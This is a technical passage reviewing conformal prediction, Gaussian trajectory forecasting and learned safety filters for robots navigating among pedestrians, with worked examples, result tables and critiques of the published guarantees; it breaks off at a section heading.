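For pedestrian forecasts, a neural network predicts the spread, and the usual training method can get it wrong. That method minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when the network gave a low probability density to what actually happened. According to *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026), one term of the penalty favours a small covariance and the other a large one, and in practice training may settle on a region that is far too small or far too large. The two terms would balance at the correct covariance if data were unlimited and errors were truly Gaussian, but real datasets are finite and their errors aren't truly Gaussian.

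Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that compares the distribution of the squared Mahalanobis distances with the chi-squared distribution they should follow, and added a term for the error of the mean. They tested it on four types of network, using the ETH and UCY recordings of pedestrians and forecasts up to 4.8 seconds ahead. For one of these networks, Social-LSTM, the results with the usual penalty resemble the calculation above. On average over the datasets, the region that should have contained 39% of the true positions contained about 54%, and the region that should have contained 99% contained about 89%. With the new penalty, the figures were about 48% and 94%.

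This is a clear improvement, but the failure rate at the 99% level is still about six times what it should be. Calibration was also worse on an unfamiliar scene. Another network, trained with the new penalty on three of the recorded scenes and tested on the fourth, had an average calibration error of 0.152, compared with 0.056 when the training and test data came from the same scene. With the usual penalty, both errors were higher, at 0.196 and 0.109. Gaussian training therefore needs something like exchangeability in practice, even though exchangeability does not appear in its formula.

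They also gave the forecasts to a planner that steered a simulated robot through the recorded crowds. The new penalty raised the share of successful runs in 10 of the 16 combinations of network and scene, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%, in the densest scene. The robot often took longer routes, as one would expect with larger regions to avoid.

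Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction takes data away from training, and that it corrects the size of a region afterwards without improving the underlying forecast. The first objection is serious for small datasets. The ETH scene was so small that their own networks overfitted it, and a calibration set would have left even less training data. The second is true of a fixed disc around a single forecast position, but an engineer can improve the Gaussian forecast first and then calibrate it. The conformal step then supplies the coverage, and the better forecast makes the region smaller. In the nonlinear system, Weisman and colleagues trained a network to turn the filter's output into asymmetric intervals and then calibrated them. The calibrated intervals were on average 19% narrower than the original Gaussian ones, but missed only 5.0% of steps instead of 15.8%.

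## The conformal predictive safety filter step by step

Strawn and colleagues place a safety filter between a navigation policy and the robot's motors. Before the robot drives, they train a neural network to predict trajectories, measure its errors to compute conformal intervals around the predictions, and train a second neural network as the filter. Both networks run at every time step while the robot drives. The policy stays unchanged, and an engineer only needs to be able to give it a situation and read off an action. The design therefore works for both GA3C-CADRL and ORCA, although ORCA is not a neural network.

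### Recordings, forecasts and radii

The method starts from recordings of how the other agents move, in separate training, calibration and test sets. The test set shows how often the finished intervals contain the true positions.

Strawn and colleagues used 20,000 training trajectories and 1,000 calibration trajectories. Generating that many in a fast simulator takes only computing time, but they are harder to get elsewhere. For a test in CARLA, a driving simulator that generates data in real time, Lindemann and colleagues collected 2,600 scenes of 30 seconds each. This gave them almost 22 hours of simulated pedestrians, but still fewer calibration trajectories than they wanted.

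At each step, the LSTM predictor returns the next seven positions of every agent. The system runs at ten steps a second, so the prediction horizon of $H=7$ is 0.7 seconds. Lindemann and colleagues instead used a social LSTM, which runs one LSTM per pedestrian and pools their internal states so that each person's forecast can reflect the people nearby. Their network forecasts only the next position. To predict later positions, they feed each forecast back in as if it were an observation, so an early error carries over into all later steps. Calibration works the same way for both predictors because it only measures the errors of the final output.

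Strawn and colleagues then calibrate a separate radius for each number of steps ahead, from one to seven. Each radius is the entry in the sorted list of calibration errors at rank

$$
p=\Bigl\lceil (n+1)\Bigl(1-\frac{\delta}{T}\Bigr)\Bigr\rceil ,
$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration trajectories and $T$ is the length of a run in steps. The radii $C_1,\dots,C_7$ normally grow with the number of steps and stay fixed once the robot is in use.

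The filter divides $\delta$ by the length of the run, $T$, rather than by the seven steps in each forecast. This rule comes from Lindemann and colleagues. A robot that replans at every step always acts on its newest forecast, so their proof needs only the one-step interval to be correct at each of the run's $T$ steps.

### Simulating the policy ahead

GA3C-CADRL returns a single action for the present step, while the intervals concern the next seven. To find out where the policy is taking the robot, the system needs the policy's next seven actions, and six of these depend on where the other agents will be by then. Strawn and colleagues use the forecasts for this. Let $\pi$ be the policy, $f$ the model of how the robot moves, and $\hat y_{t+h}$ the forecast positions of all the other agents, with $\hat y_t$ equal to their present positions. Starting from $\bar x_t=x_t$, the simulation repeats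 two operations for $h=0,\dots,H-1$:

$$
\bar u_{t+h}=\pi(\bar x_{t+h},\hat y_{t+h}),\qquad
\bar x_{t+h+1}=f(\bar x_{t+h},\bar u_{t+h}).
$$

In each round, the policy picks an action, the model moves the simulated robot by one step, and the other agents move to their forecast positions for that step. After seven rounds, the result is a nominal path, which the robot would take without a filter if every forecast were right.

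The extra queries take little time. Everett and colleagues measured 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds for one GA3C-CADRL decision on an ordinary desktop processor, so seven decisions take about 3 of the 100 milliseconds available per step.

The quality of the nominal path is less certain. GA3C-CADRL also needs each neighbour's velocity, which the forecasts provide only as differences between successive positions. At ten steps a second, a 5 cm error in that difference becomes a velocity error of 0.5 m/s, a third of normal walking speed. Slight jitter in a forecast can therefore make the simulated policy swerve even though each position is nearly correct. The forecasts also stay the same whatever the simulated robot does, so the simulated neighbours don't move aside in response to it.

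### What the filter network has to achieve

The filter looks for a plan that stays close to the nominal path and far enough from everyone else. Let $\bar p_{t+h}$ be the robot's position on the nominal path and $p_{t+h}$ its position under the filter's plan. Written with squared distances, the problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+H-1}}\ & \sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert p_{t+h}-\bar p_{t+h}\rVert^2\\
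\text{subject to}\ & \lVert p_{t+h}-\hat y^{\,j}_{t+h}\rVert\ \ge\ C_h+\epsilon
\quad\text{for every neighbour } j \text{ and every step } h .
\end{aligned}
$$

As before, $C_h$ is the margin for forecast error and $\epsilon$ is the smallest safe distance. If the person is within $C_h$ of the forecast position, a robot at least $C_h+\epsilon$ from that position is at least $\epsilon$ from the person.

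In an invented example, a plan puts the robot 0.9 m from a pedestrian's forecast position, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5 m. If $C=0.3$ m, the required distance $\epsilon + C$ is 0.8 m and the plan passes, since a pedestrian 0.3 m closer than forecast would still be 0.6 m away. If $C=0.6$ m, the required distance is 1.1 m and the plan falls 0.2 m short, since a pedestrian at the near edge of the disc would be only 0.3 m away. The robot must then change its path or wait.

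The turn need not be sharp. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and has all seven steps to move 0.2 m sideways has to turn by about 17 degrees. Waiting can also help, because the forecast for a given moment covers a shorter time as that moment approaches, and its radius normally shrinks. If the conflict is seven steps away now, the radius may have fallen from 0.6 m to 0.3 m by the time it is three steps away. A path that passes 0.9 m from the same forecast position will then be acceptable.

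Strawn and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 m in their experiment. Whether this is enough to prevent collisions depends on how the distance is measured. Everett and colleagues define a collision as two agents' centres being closer than the sum of their radii. If $\epsilon$ is also measured between centres, 0.5 m is just enough for two agents with a radius of 0.25 m, but two agents with a radius of 0.5 m would need 1.0 m.

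The predictive filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger tends to intervene late because its objective depends only on the first action. Strawn and colleagues instead compare the whole path, so a conflict at the seventh step can change the first action if the robot cannot turn sharply enough to make the whole correction at the end.

### Training with a penalty

Staying outside a disc is a difficult constraint for an optimiser. A robot may be able to pass a pedestrian safely on either the left or the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the pedestrian. A solver that improves a plan little by little can therefore get stuck on the worse side. Lindemann and colleagues solve their version of the problem with a general-purpose nonlinear solver at every step. Strawn and colleagues instead train a neural network in advance, on many situations, to output the whole sequence of seven actions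 in a single pass once the robot is running.

A neural network's output layer cannot easily enforce a distance constraint, so training turns the constraint into a penalty. A typical loss of this kind is

$$
\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert p_{t+h}-\bar p_{t+h}\rVert^2
+\lambda\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j}\max\bigl(0,\ C_h+\epsilon-\lVert p_{t+h}-\hat y^{\,j}_{t+h}\rVert\bigr).
$$

The second sum is zero when the plan keeps every required distance and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a shortfall counts relative to a departure from the nominal path. Because the motion model is a formula, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to any action would affect the later positions and the loss.

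The plan that was 0.2 m short illustrates the effect of the weight $\lambda$. If the robot moves $s$ metres directly away from the forecast position at that step, the loss is $s^2+\lambda(0.2-s)$, which is smallest at $s=\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is below 0.4. With $\lambda=0.2$, the robot moves only 0.1 m and stays 0.1 m too close. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or above, it moves the full 0.2 m. If the penalty uses the square of the shortfall instead, the best move is $s=0.2\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is less than 0.2 m for any finite weight. The robot is still 1.8 cm too close with a weight of 10 and 2 mm too close with a weight of 100.

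These are the best possible plans, and a trained network only approximates them. The network's output also varies continuously with its input. As a forecast moves from one side of the robot's path to the other, the plan must change from passing on one side to passing on the other, so some inputs will produce a plan in between. That is harmless if the robot slows down, but dangerous if it drives straight on. A low average penalty in training does not show which plan the network has learned.

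For each neighbour, an engineer could measure the seven distances in the finished plan before the robot moves, which would take very little computation. This check would find such errors, but the robot would need a fallback manoeuvre for plans that fail it.

### The online loop

While the robot is moving, the system repeats the following steps ten times a second.

1. The sensors supply the current positions of the robot and the other agents, and the system adds them to the history.
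2. The LSTM forecasts the next seven positions of every other agent.
3. The simulation runs the policy against these forecasts and produces the nominal path.
4. The filter network outputs seven actions that should stay close to this path and outside the enlarged discs.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the loop starts again with new observations.

Discarding six of the seven actions lets the filter plan again with a forecast based on one more observation. Lindemann and colleagues tested replanning in their own planner, in a simulated scene with three pedestrians, by comparing a plan fixed at the start with one recomputed at every step. Their measure was a cost that rises with the robot's speed and therefore with the length of its path. Replanning reduced the average cost over 500 test trajectories by 11%, from 414 to 367, because the fixed plan had to avoid the large discs around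 the forecasts furthest ahead in time.

With a horizon of 0.7 seconds, the filter acts only in the last part of an encounter. If a robot moving at 1 m/s and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s approach each other head-on, the gap between them shrinks by 1.75 m within the horizon. With a required distance of 0.8 m at the seventh step, the filter first changes the robot's path when they are 2.55 m apart. Until then, the policy alone determines whether the robot passes on a sensible side or heads into a narrow gap. A longer horizon would give the filter more time, but the later forecasts would be less accurate and their discs larger.

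### The collision experiment

Strawn and colleagues tested GA3C-CADRL and ORCA with and without the filter in *gym-collision-avoidance*, the open-source simulator that Everett and colleagues released with GA3C-CADRL. An episode ends when the agents reach their goals, collide or run out of time. The tests used scenes with two, four and six agents, a failure probability of $\delta=0.01$ and runs of about 80 steps, or eight seconds. The results for four agents, per 1,000 runs, are below. The last column is the number of runs left after subtracting the failures.

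| Controller, four agents | Collisions | Timeouts | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C-CADRL | 49 | 14 | 937 |
| GA3C-CADRL with filter | 10 | 8 | 982 |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 970 |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 983 |

The drop from 49 collisions to 10 is far too large to be chance, but the other differences are weaker evidence. If the runs are independent and the filter had no effect on timeouts, a gap at least as large as the one between ORCA's 27 and 15 timeouts would occur in roughly one comparison in eleven, and a gap at least as large as the one between GA3C-CADRL's 14 and 8 would occur in more than one in four. The difference between three collisions and two could easily be chance. If Strawn and colleagues used the same starting positions with and without the filter, a run-by-run comparison could be more conclusive than these totals.

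GA3C-CADRL collided in 0.8% of four-agent scenarios in its developers' tests, where every agent ran the same policy. In the tests of the safety filter, the vehicle dynamics were different and the neighbours followed another learned policy. GA3C-CADRL collided in 4.9% of those scenarios without the filter and 1.0% with it. The two sets of scenarios aren't identical, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the filter mostly made up for a mismatch between the policy's training and its new surroundings.

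The fall in timeouts is harder to explain. The filter is designed only to follow the policy's path at a safe distance from other agents, which should not bring the robot to its goal more often. Perhaps the small detours break up standoffs in which two agents keep blocking each other. ORCA is prone to such standoffs, and it had the most timeouts without the filter.

The abstract's claim that the approach "minimizes the number of collisions" is too strong for these figures. ORCA without a filter collided three times, compared with ten for GA3C-CADRL with the filter. GA3C-CADRL with the filter failed in fewer runs overall, 18 compared with 30, because it had far fewer timeouts. Which controller is better depends on how much worse a collision is than a timeout. Ten collisions in 1,000 runs equals the accepted failure rate of 1%, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate from about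 0.5% to 1.8%.

Strawn and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation, where they did not have to account for errors in sensing people's positions. Everett and colleagues ran the unfiltered policy on a ground robot that had to estimate these positions from its own sensors. A filter on such a robot would base its forecasts on the estimates. Calibration can account for the added error if the calibration recordings come from the same sensors and an independent measurement supplies the true positions.

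### Gaussian intervals and the headline figures

Strawn and colleagues also replaced the conformal intervals with Gaussian ones. The Gaussian intervals contained the true positions 100% of the time, more than the 99% required by $\delta=0.01$. This extra coverage slowed the robot, which took 10.05 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 8.28 seconds with the conformal intervals.

A Gaussian can also make the intervals too narrow, as in the earlier example of people who change their minds. The simulated agents may have had the opposite kind of error distribution, because an agent with a limited speed can only stray so far from its forecast in 0.7 seconds, while a Gaussian has no such limit. Real pedestrians also have a top speed, but their mix of ordinary and surprising movements could be quite different. The experiment therefore shows that the Gaussian assumption made the intervals wider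 than necessary for these agents and this predictor, but it is weak evidence about whether they would be too wide or too narrow for real pedestrians.

The paper's main claims are an 80% reduction in collisions for GA3C-CADRL, a 67% reduction in failures for ORCA, and an 18% advantage over the Gaussian variant. The four-agent results match the first and third claims. Collisions fell from 49 to 10, a reduction of 80%, and the time to the goal was 8.28 seconds, 18% less than the Gaussian variant's 10.05. The shorter time does not necessarily mean a shorter path, since a robot that stops to wait arrives later without driving any farther.

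The 67% reduction does not match the four-agent results, in which ORCA's timeouts fell from 27 to 15, or by 44%. Counting collisions as well gives a reduction of 43%. Strawn and colleagues also report averages over the runs with two, four and six agents, and the 67% probably comes from those. If so, the filter must have removed a larger share of the failures with two or six agents than with four. The figures for a particular group size are therefore a better guide to what the filter does in a scene of that size.

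### Is the calibration set large enough?

The stated procedure does not fit the stated size of the calibration set. The calculations that follow are not in the paper. With $\delta$ divided by $T$, a finite radius requires at least $T/\delta-1$ calibration trajectories, which is 7,999 for $\delta=0.01$ and $T=80$. With the 1,000 trajectories of the experiment, the rank is

$$
p=\Bigl\lceil 1001\Bigl(1-\frac{0.01}{80}\Bigr)\Bigr\rceil=\lceil 1000.87\rceil=1001 ,
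$$

which is the infinite value at the end of the list, so no plan could satisfy the constraint. The filtered robots did reach their goals, so their radii must have come from a different calculation.

Strawn and colleagues may have divided $\delta$ by the seven steps of the horizon. That requires only 699 trajectories, and with 1,000 it gives $p=1000$, so each radius would be the largest calibration error at that step. The seven intervals of any one forecast would then all hold with a probability of at least 99%, as intended. Over a run, however, the robot acts on 80 one-step intervals. If each fails with a probability of up to 1/1001, then by the union bound, up to 8.0% of runs could include a failure.

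They could also have pooled forecasts from many moments of each trajectory. An 80-step run allows more than 70 seven-step forecasts, so 1,000 runs would yield over 70,000 errors for each number of steps ahead, and the rank would fall well within the list of errors. But the proof of coverage would no longer apply, because errors from the same trajectory are not separate examples. It is unclear from the paper which calculation produced the radii.

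Lindemann and colleagues had a similar shortage of calibration trajectories in their CARLA test, so they divided $\delta=0.05$ by only 30, although a run lasted 60 steps. With their 1,500 trajectories, dividing by 60 would have given a finite radius, but it would have been the largest error in the calibration set. Dividing by 30 gave the second largest. They state that the resulting intervals are valid for 30 steps, half of the run.

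The collision guarantee depends on the connection between the radii and the promised 1%, and the mismatch affects that connection. The collision counts are measurements, so they remain valid whatever the radii were. The mismatch would have been easy to avoid, since moving 6,999 of the 20,000 training trajectories to the calibration set would have brought that set to the required size.

### One score for the whole forecast

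Strawn later adopted a method that does not divide $\delta$. *Multi-Agent Path Finding Among Dynamic Uncontrollable Agents with Statistical Safety Guarantees* (Strawn, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-Solver, which plans routes for groups of robots on a grid, such as a warehouse floor, among agents it cannot control. CP-Solver searches for routes that avoid the conformal intervals around the other agents' forecast positions. It uses no reinforcement-learning policy or filter network.

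CP-Solver gives each calibration scene a single score, the largest scaled error over all agents and steps. It multiplies the errors at step $h$ by a constant $\alpha_h$ instead of dividing them by $\sigma_h$, so the radius at that step is $C/\alpha_h$, where $C$ is the conformal quantile of the scores. It uses the first part of the calibration set to choose the constants and the second part to compute the quantile.

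The method for choosing the constants comes from *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023). It finds the constants that minimise the quantile of the scores on the first part of the data. Both the maximum and the quantile are awkward to optimise directly, so the method rewrites them as linear conditions. The result is a linear complementarity program, which is a linear problem with the added rule that in certain pairs of quantities at least one must be zero. This program has the same optimal value as the original problem.

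The 2023 experiment had enough data for this approach. If half of its 1,000 calibration trajectories had been used to choose the constants, the other 500 would have given a rank of $\lceil 501\times 0.99\rceil=496$, the fifth-largest score. Radii based on that score would cover all seven steps of one forecast with 99% probability. Also taking the maximum over every moment of the run, as Stamouli and colleagues do, would extend the coverage to the whole run without more trajectories, but the radii would be larger.

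CP-Solver also limits which cells each disc blocks. A grid cell is blocked at step $h$ only if it lies within the radius and the agent could reach it in $h$ moves. The discs are symmetrical, so without this rule they could block cells the agent couldn't reach in time, such as those behind a wall.

In tests with $\delta=0.05$ on three warehouse maps and two video-game maps, with 100 instances per map, the intervals covered between 96.2% and 98.7% of the forecasts. When ten robots followed a single plan for the whole task, collisions occurred in none of 100 runs with one or three uncontrolled agents, and in two of 100 with five. When the robots replanned every ten steps over a 100-step run, the counts rose to one, three and four with one, three and five uncontrolled agents, respectively. Strawn and colleagues compare these with the accepted 5%, but the intervals apply to ten steps at a time.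 A run contains ten such windows, so a union bound would allow collisions in up to half of the runs. The low collision rates therefore reflect the test conditions as well as the calibration.

A much simpler planner had even fewer collisions on average than CP-Solver. It treated every uncontrolled agent as a stationary obstacle for the whole planning window. The blocked cells forced many robots to wait or take another route, so they completed fewer tasks. CP-Solver completed more tasks because its robots kept moving, which also brought them closer to the other agents. In the tests, a better predictor improved the results more than a much longer forecast did, which supports the earlier filter's short horizon.

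## The collision guarantee and its premises

Conformal intervals are meant to support a guarantee that, over a whole run, the robot comes closer than the safe distance $\epsilon$ to a person with probability at most $\delta$. The argument for this bound has five premises.

1. The calibration trajectories represent the people the robot will meet.
2. The robot's movements do not change how those people move.
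3. Every plan the robot carries out keeps a distance of at least $C_h+\epsilon$ from every forecast position.
4. The robot detects everyone who could get in its way and knows where they are.
5. The robot moves as its model predicts.

Let $p$ be the robot's position at some step, $y$ a person's true position and $\hat y$ the forecast. By the triangle inequality, the direct line from $p$ to $\hat y$ is never longer than the detour through $y$:

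$$
\lVert p-\hat y\rVert\ \le\ \lVert p-y\rVert+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert .
$$

Rearranging gives

$$
\lVert p-y\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert p-\hat y\rVert-\lVert y-\hat y\rVert\ \ge\ (C_h+\epsilon)-C_h=\epsilon .
$$

Premises 3 and 5 ensure that the robot's actual position is at least $C_h+\epsilon$ from the forecast. Premises 1, 2 and 4 ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the person is within $C_h$ of the forecast at every step the argument uses.

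The $1-\delta$ is the only part of the guarantee that comes from statistics. If the robot's plans break the distance constraint in a share $\beta$ of runs, the union bound limits the collision probability to at most $\delta+\beta$, but conformal prediction does not estimate $\beta$. Premise 1 fails when people behave differently from those in the recordings, and premise 2 fails when people react to the robot.

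The true collision rate can also be far below $\delta$, because a person who leaves the disc by walking away from the robot counts as a miss but is in no danger.

### Planning once and replanning

Lindemann and colleagues prove the bound for two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller plans the whole mission of $T$ steps at the start and carries out that plan without making new observations. All its forecasts are made at time 0, so the proof requires all $T$ of the original intervals to hold. The optimiser has to find a feasible plan only once, but the discs for the last steps can be so large that no such plan exists, as happened in their CARLA test.

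A closed-loop controller replans at every step. The plan made at time $t$ has to satisfy constraints for every step from $t+1$ to the horizon, but the robot carries out only the first action, so its position at $t+1$ has to satisfy only the constraint for $t+1$, which uses the one-step interval. At $t+1$ the robot makes a new forecast and a new plan, and the same argument applies. If all $T$ one-step intervals hold and every plan is feasible, the robot keeps its distance throughout the run. An interval for five steps ahead can miss without affecting the proof, because the robot replaces that part of the plan before acting on it.

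The proof would allow a horizon of one step, but a robot that looked only a tenth of a second ahead could satisfy every constraint until it was just outside a disc and moving too fast to stay out. It would then have no feasible plan. Lindemann and colleagues warn that short horizons can cause this problem, and their closed-loop theorem assumes feasibility at every step. Intervals further ahead help the robot avoid such states, but they do not guarantee that it can stop. *KEPT* (2026), which concerns navigation in enclosed spaces with poor sensing, points out that earlier conformal planners and filters leave the braking distance to a moving region out of the planning condition.

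Both theorems apply to any constraint that keeps a function $c(x,y)$ of the robot's state and the other agents' positions at or above zero, provided that moving an agent by one metre changes $c$ by at most a constant $L$. The required margin is then $L\,C_h$, with $L=1$ for a distance. The same proof therefore covers a robot that has to stay close to someone, for example to follow them.

### The planner's test results

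Lindemann and colleagues first tested the intervals alone, on three simulated pedestrians who followed the ORCA rule. They used 2,000 calibration trajectories, a mission of 20 steps and $\delta=0.05$. In 498 of 500 test trajectories, the pedestrians stayed inside all the intervals forecast at time 0. The miss rate of 0.4% is compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%, far below the allowed 5%. This is good evidence for the coverage claim when the test and calibration data come from the same simulator. It also shows how conservative the union bound is.

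The CARLA test covered the whole planner. A car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians, and the planner ran twice a second with a five-second horizon. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs with $\delta=0.05$. Lindemann and colleagues think this confirms the closed-loop theorem, but they had changed the method in ways the theorem does not cover.

The simulated car did not move exactly as the planner's simple vehicle model predicted, so the planner could not always find a feasible plan. Lindemann and colleagues added slack variables, which let the solver fall short of the required distance in exchange for a penalty. The solver then always returns a plan, but the plan may violate premise 3. They also divided $\delta$ by $T=30$ instead of the mission's 60 steps, so the union bound allows a failure probability of up to $60\times 0.05/30=10\%$ over the whole mission.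 Finally, for each number of steps ahead, they calibrated a separate radius for each moment of the mission but used only the smallest. The radii were similar, but the smallest is too small for at least some of the other moments.

The shorter $T$ and smaller radii did no visible harm, since 99.985% of the one-step intervals contained the true value and the calculation required only 99.83%. One violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true violation rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%, so the result is consistent with the 5% bound, but 100 runs are too few to establish it.

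### When the filter is a neural network

A solver with hard constraints either satisfies them or reports that it cannot, but the penalty-trained filter network of Strawn and colleagues can break the distance constraint without warning. Their guarantee assumes that the network solves the constrained problem, and they name the approximate training as one reason the guarantee may not hold exactly in practice. They do not report how often the network's plans broke the constraint, so $\beta$ is unknown.

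The collision count is too imprecise to show that the filtered policy meets its risk tolerance. Strawn and colleagues describe the policy's 10 collisions in 1,000 runs as matching that tolerance, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A test of this size would have to produce no more than four collisions to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

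The count also does not show why the ten collisions happened. People may have left their discs, plans may have entered the discs, or neighbours may have reacted to the robot. A record of the planned distances and forecast errors in those ten runs would have helped distinguish these causes.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) show how much learned filters can differ. Their filters are based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a safety value. The value is positive if the best possible controller can avoid failure forever and negative if failure is inevitable. Computing exact values takes too much computation for systems with many variables, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them, each with a matching safe policy that takes over from the nominal one when the value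 gets too low. They used conformal prediction to measure how far each network overestimated the safety that its own policy achieved, and subtracted this margin from the value used to decide when to switch.

Tabbara and colleagues trained five such filters that differed only in the random seed. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic, the car violated safety in 46% of 50 trials without a filter, and in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22% of trials with the five filters. The worst filter had the largest conformal margin, so it should have been the most cautious. The researchers think it switched to its safe policy too early. That policy had been trained mainly on situations in which the car was about to become unsafe, and an early switch put it in situations that were rare in its training. A larger margin therefore helps only if the controller that takes over can handle the extra situations.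 An ensemble that always followed the network with the highest calibrated value had violations in 4% of trials, close to the best single filter.

Tabbara and colleagues also certify the finished system by testing it as a whole. They run it $N$ times from starting states that represent actual use, count the $k$ runs that fail, and describe the failure probability by a $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,N-k)$ distribution. For ten failures in 1,000 runs, this distribution has a mean of 1.1%, and 95% of it lies below 1.7%. That limit is also the standard one-sided confidence bound for a proportion. All failures count, so the method works without identifying whether the predictor, the filter or the vehicle model caused them. The test runs must resemble the robot's later use, which is premise 1 applied to the entire system.

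### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

A filter can also monitor its own errors while it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposes Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which changes how readily a learned filter intervenes. It builds on the same kind of safety value, a rating $Q$ that a network gives each action. An ordinary filter switches to the safe policy when the nominal action's rating falls below a fixed threshold.

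After every step, the adaptive filter recalculates the last rating using the new observation. If the original rating was too high, the difference is the error; if it was too low, the error is zero. The filter keeps a list of these errors and takes their $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile, $q_t$. It allows the nominal action only if

$$
Q-q_t\ \ge\ \gamma\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\,l ,
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin, $l$ is a measure of the present distance to the nearest obstacle, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to one. Suppose that $\gamma=0.98$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $l=2$, so the right-hand side is 0.138. An action with a rating of 1.5 passes if $q_t=0.4$. If recent errors have raised $q_t$ to 1.4, the same action fails and the safe policy takes over.

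The filter then updates the error rate it allows itself:

$$
\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).
$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha=0.2$ and a learning rate of $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore offsets four successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20%. After many misses, $q_t$ becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over regardless of the rating.

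This long-run rate holds without exchangeability. After $T$ steps, the observed miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$
\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.
$$

If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the miss rate can be at most 23% after 600 steps. After 80 steps, the length of a run in the experiments by Strawn and colleagues, it can still be as high as 41%.

Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that drives forward and can only steer, and on CarGoal, a harder simulated driving task. Both controllers worked from camera images. In some Dubins tests, the researchers disturbed the car's speed or steering in ways that did not occur in training. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 600 for the Dubins car and 1,000 for CarGoal.

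| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, same as training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Dubins car, speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Dubins car, steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Dubins car, both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal, $\alpha=0.2$ | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |
| CarGoal, $\alpha=0.1$ | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

The Dubins car reached all its goals with either filter. In CarGoal, the unfiltered policy reached 5.9 goals per run, while the fixed-threshold filter reached 1.2 and the adaptive filter reached 1.2 with $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.8 with $\alpha=0.1$. Most of this drop came from using a filter at all. Adapting the threshold made the filter much safer by this measure and lowered the count by at most another 0.4 goals per run.

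The measure is a weakness because it counts a step as unsafe when the learned safety value is too low, whether or not the car hits anything. Huriot and colleagues do not report collisions. The network can underestimate safety, so a low value does not always mean that a collision is coming. Overestimates are worse because the filter checks each value largely against the same network's value for the next state. If both are too high by a similar amount, there is hardly any error for the filter to correct. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft safety guarantee. It limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong over a long period, but it gives no collision probability for a run.

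The filter also starts with no record of errors, so the researchers advise choosing a safe first action. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a related method that is most cautious at the start, when it has little data. The method uses earlier trajectories to cap the adaptive radius, and its bound on the share of misses within a new trajectory holds with a chosen probability.

### People the robot does not see

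The collision guarantee covers only people the robot has detected. If someone steps out from behind a parked van, the robot has no forecast for them until it detects them, so the filter draws no disc around them. It passes the nominal action, even though all its intervals may be correct. If the robot fails to detect someone in its path in 1% of runs, a 1% bound on the probability of collision rises to 2%.

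Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, use conformal prediction to decide how far a drone in a cave should stay from the walls its sensors detect, with a larger margin when dust or fog reduces visibility. They explicitly limit their coverage claim to surfaces that are in view, unobstructed and within range, because conformal prediction "cannot certify unperceived obstacles". Combining lidar with a thermal camera lets the drone detect surfaces that one of the sensors misses, but neither can detect surfaces around a corner.

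An engineer could still account for how often the robot fails to detect someone. If an independent measurement records everyone present during calibration, the engineer can assign an infinite nonconformity score to any scene in which the robot misses a person. With one score per scene, the radius stays finite as long as such scenes are rarer than about $\delta$, and the guarantee then covers detection as well. Missed detections take up part of the accepted failure probability, so less is left for forecast errors and the discs must be larger. The robot still has no disc around a person it doesn't detect, but the accepted 1% failure probability now includes runs in which a missing disc leads to a failure.

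Errors in position are easier to handle, because a larger margin can compensate for them. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates the detected obstacle regions to allow for sensor error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a set of possible states for the agent and restricts its actions accordingly, and it uses aircraft taxiing as an example.

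Sensing errors can be large. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) tests navigation with three sensing faults based on earlier measurements: lidar that misses glass 18.8% of the time, obstructions that hide 57.5% of obstacles, and an error in the robot's position with a standard deviation of half a metre. A margin can cover the position error, but it forces wide detours and doesn't protect against hidden obstacles.

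### A robot that does not follow its model

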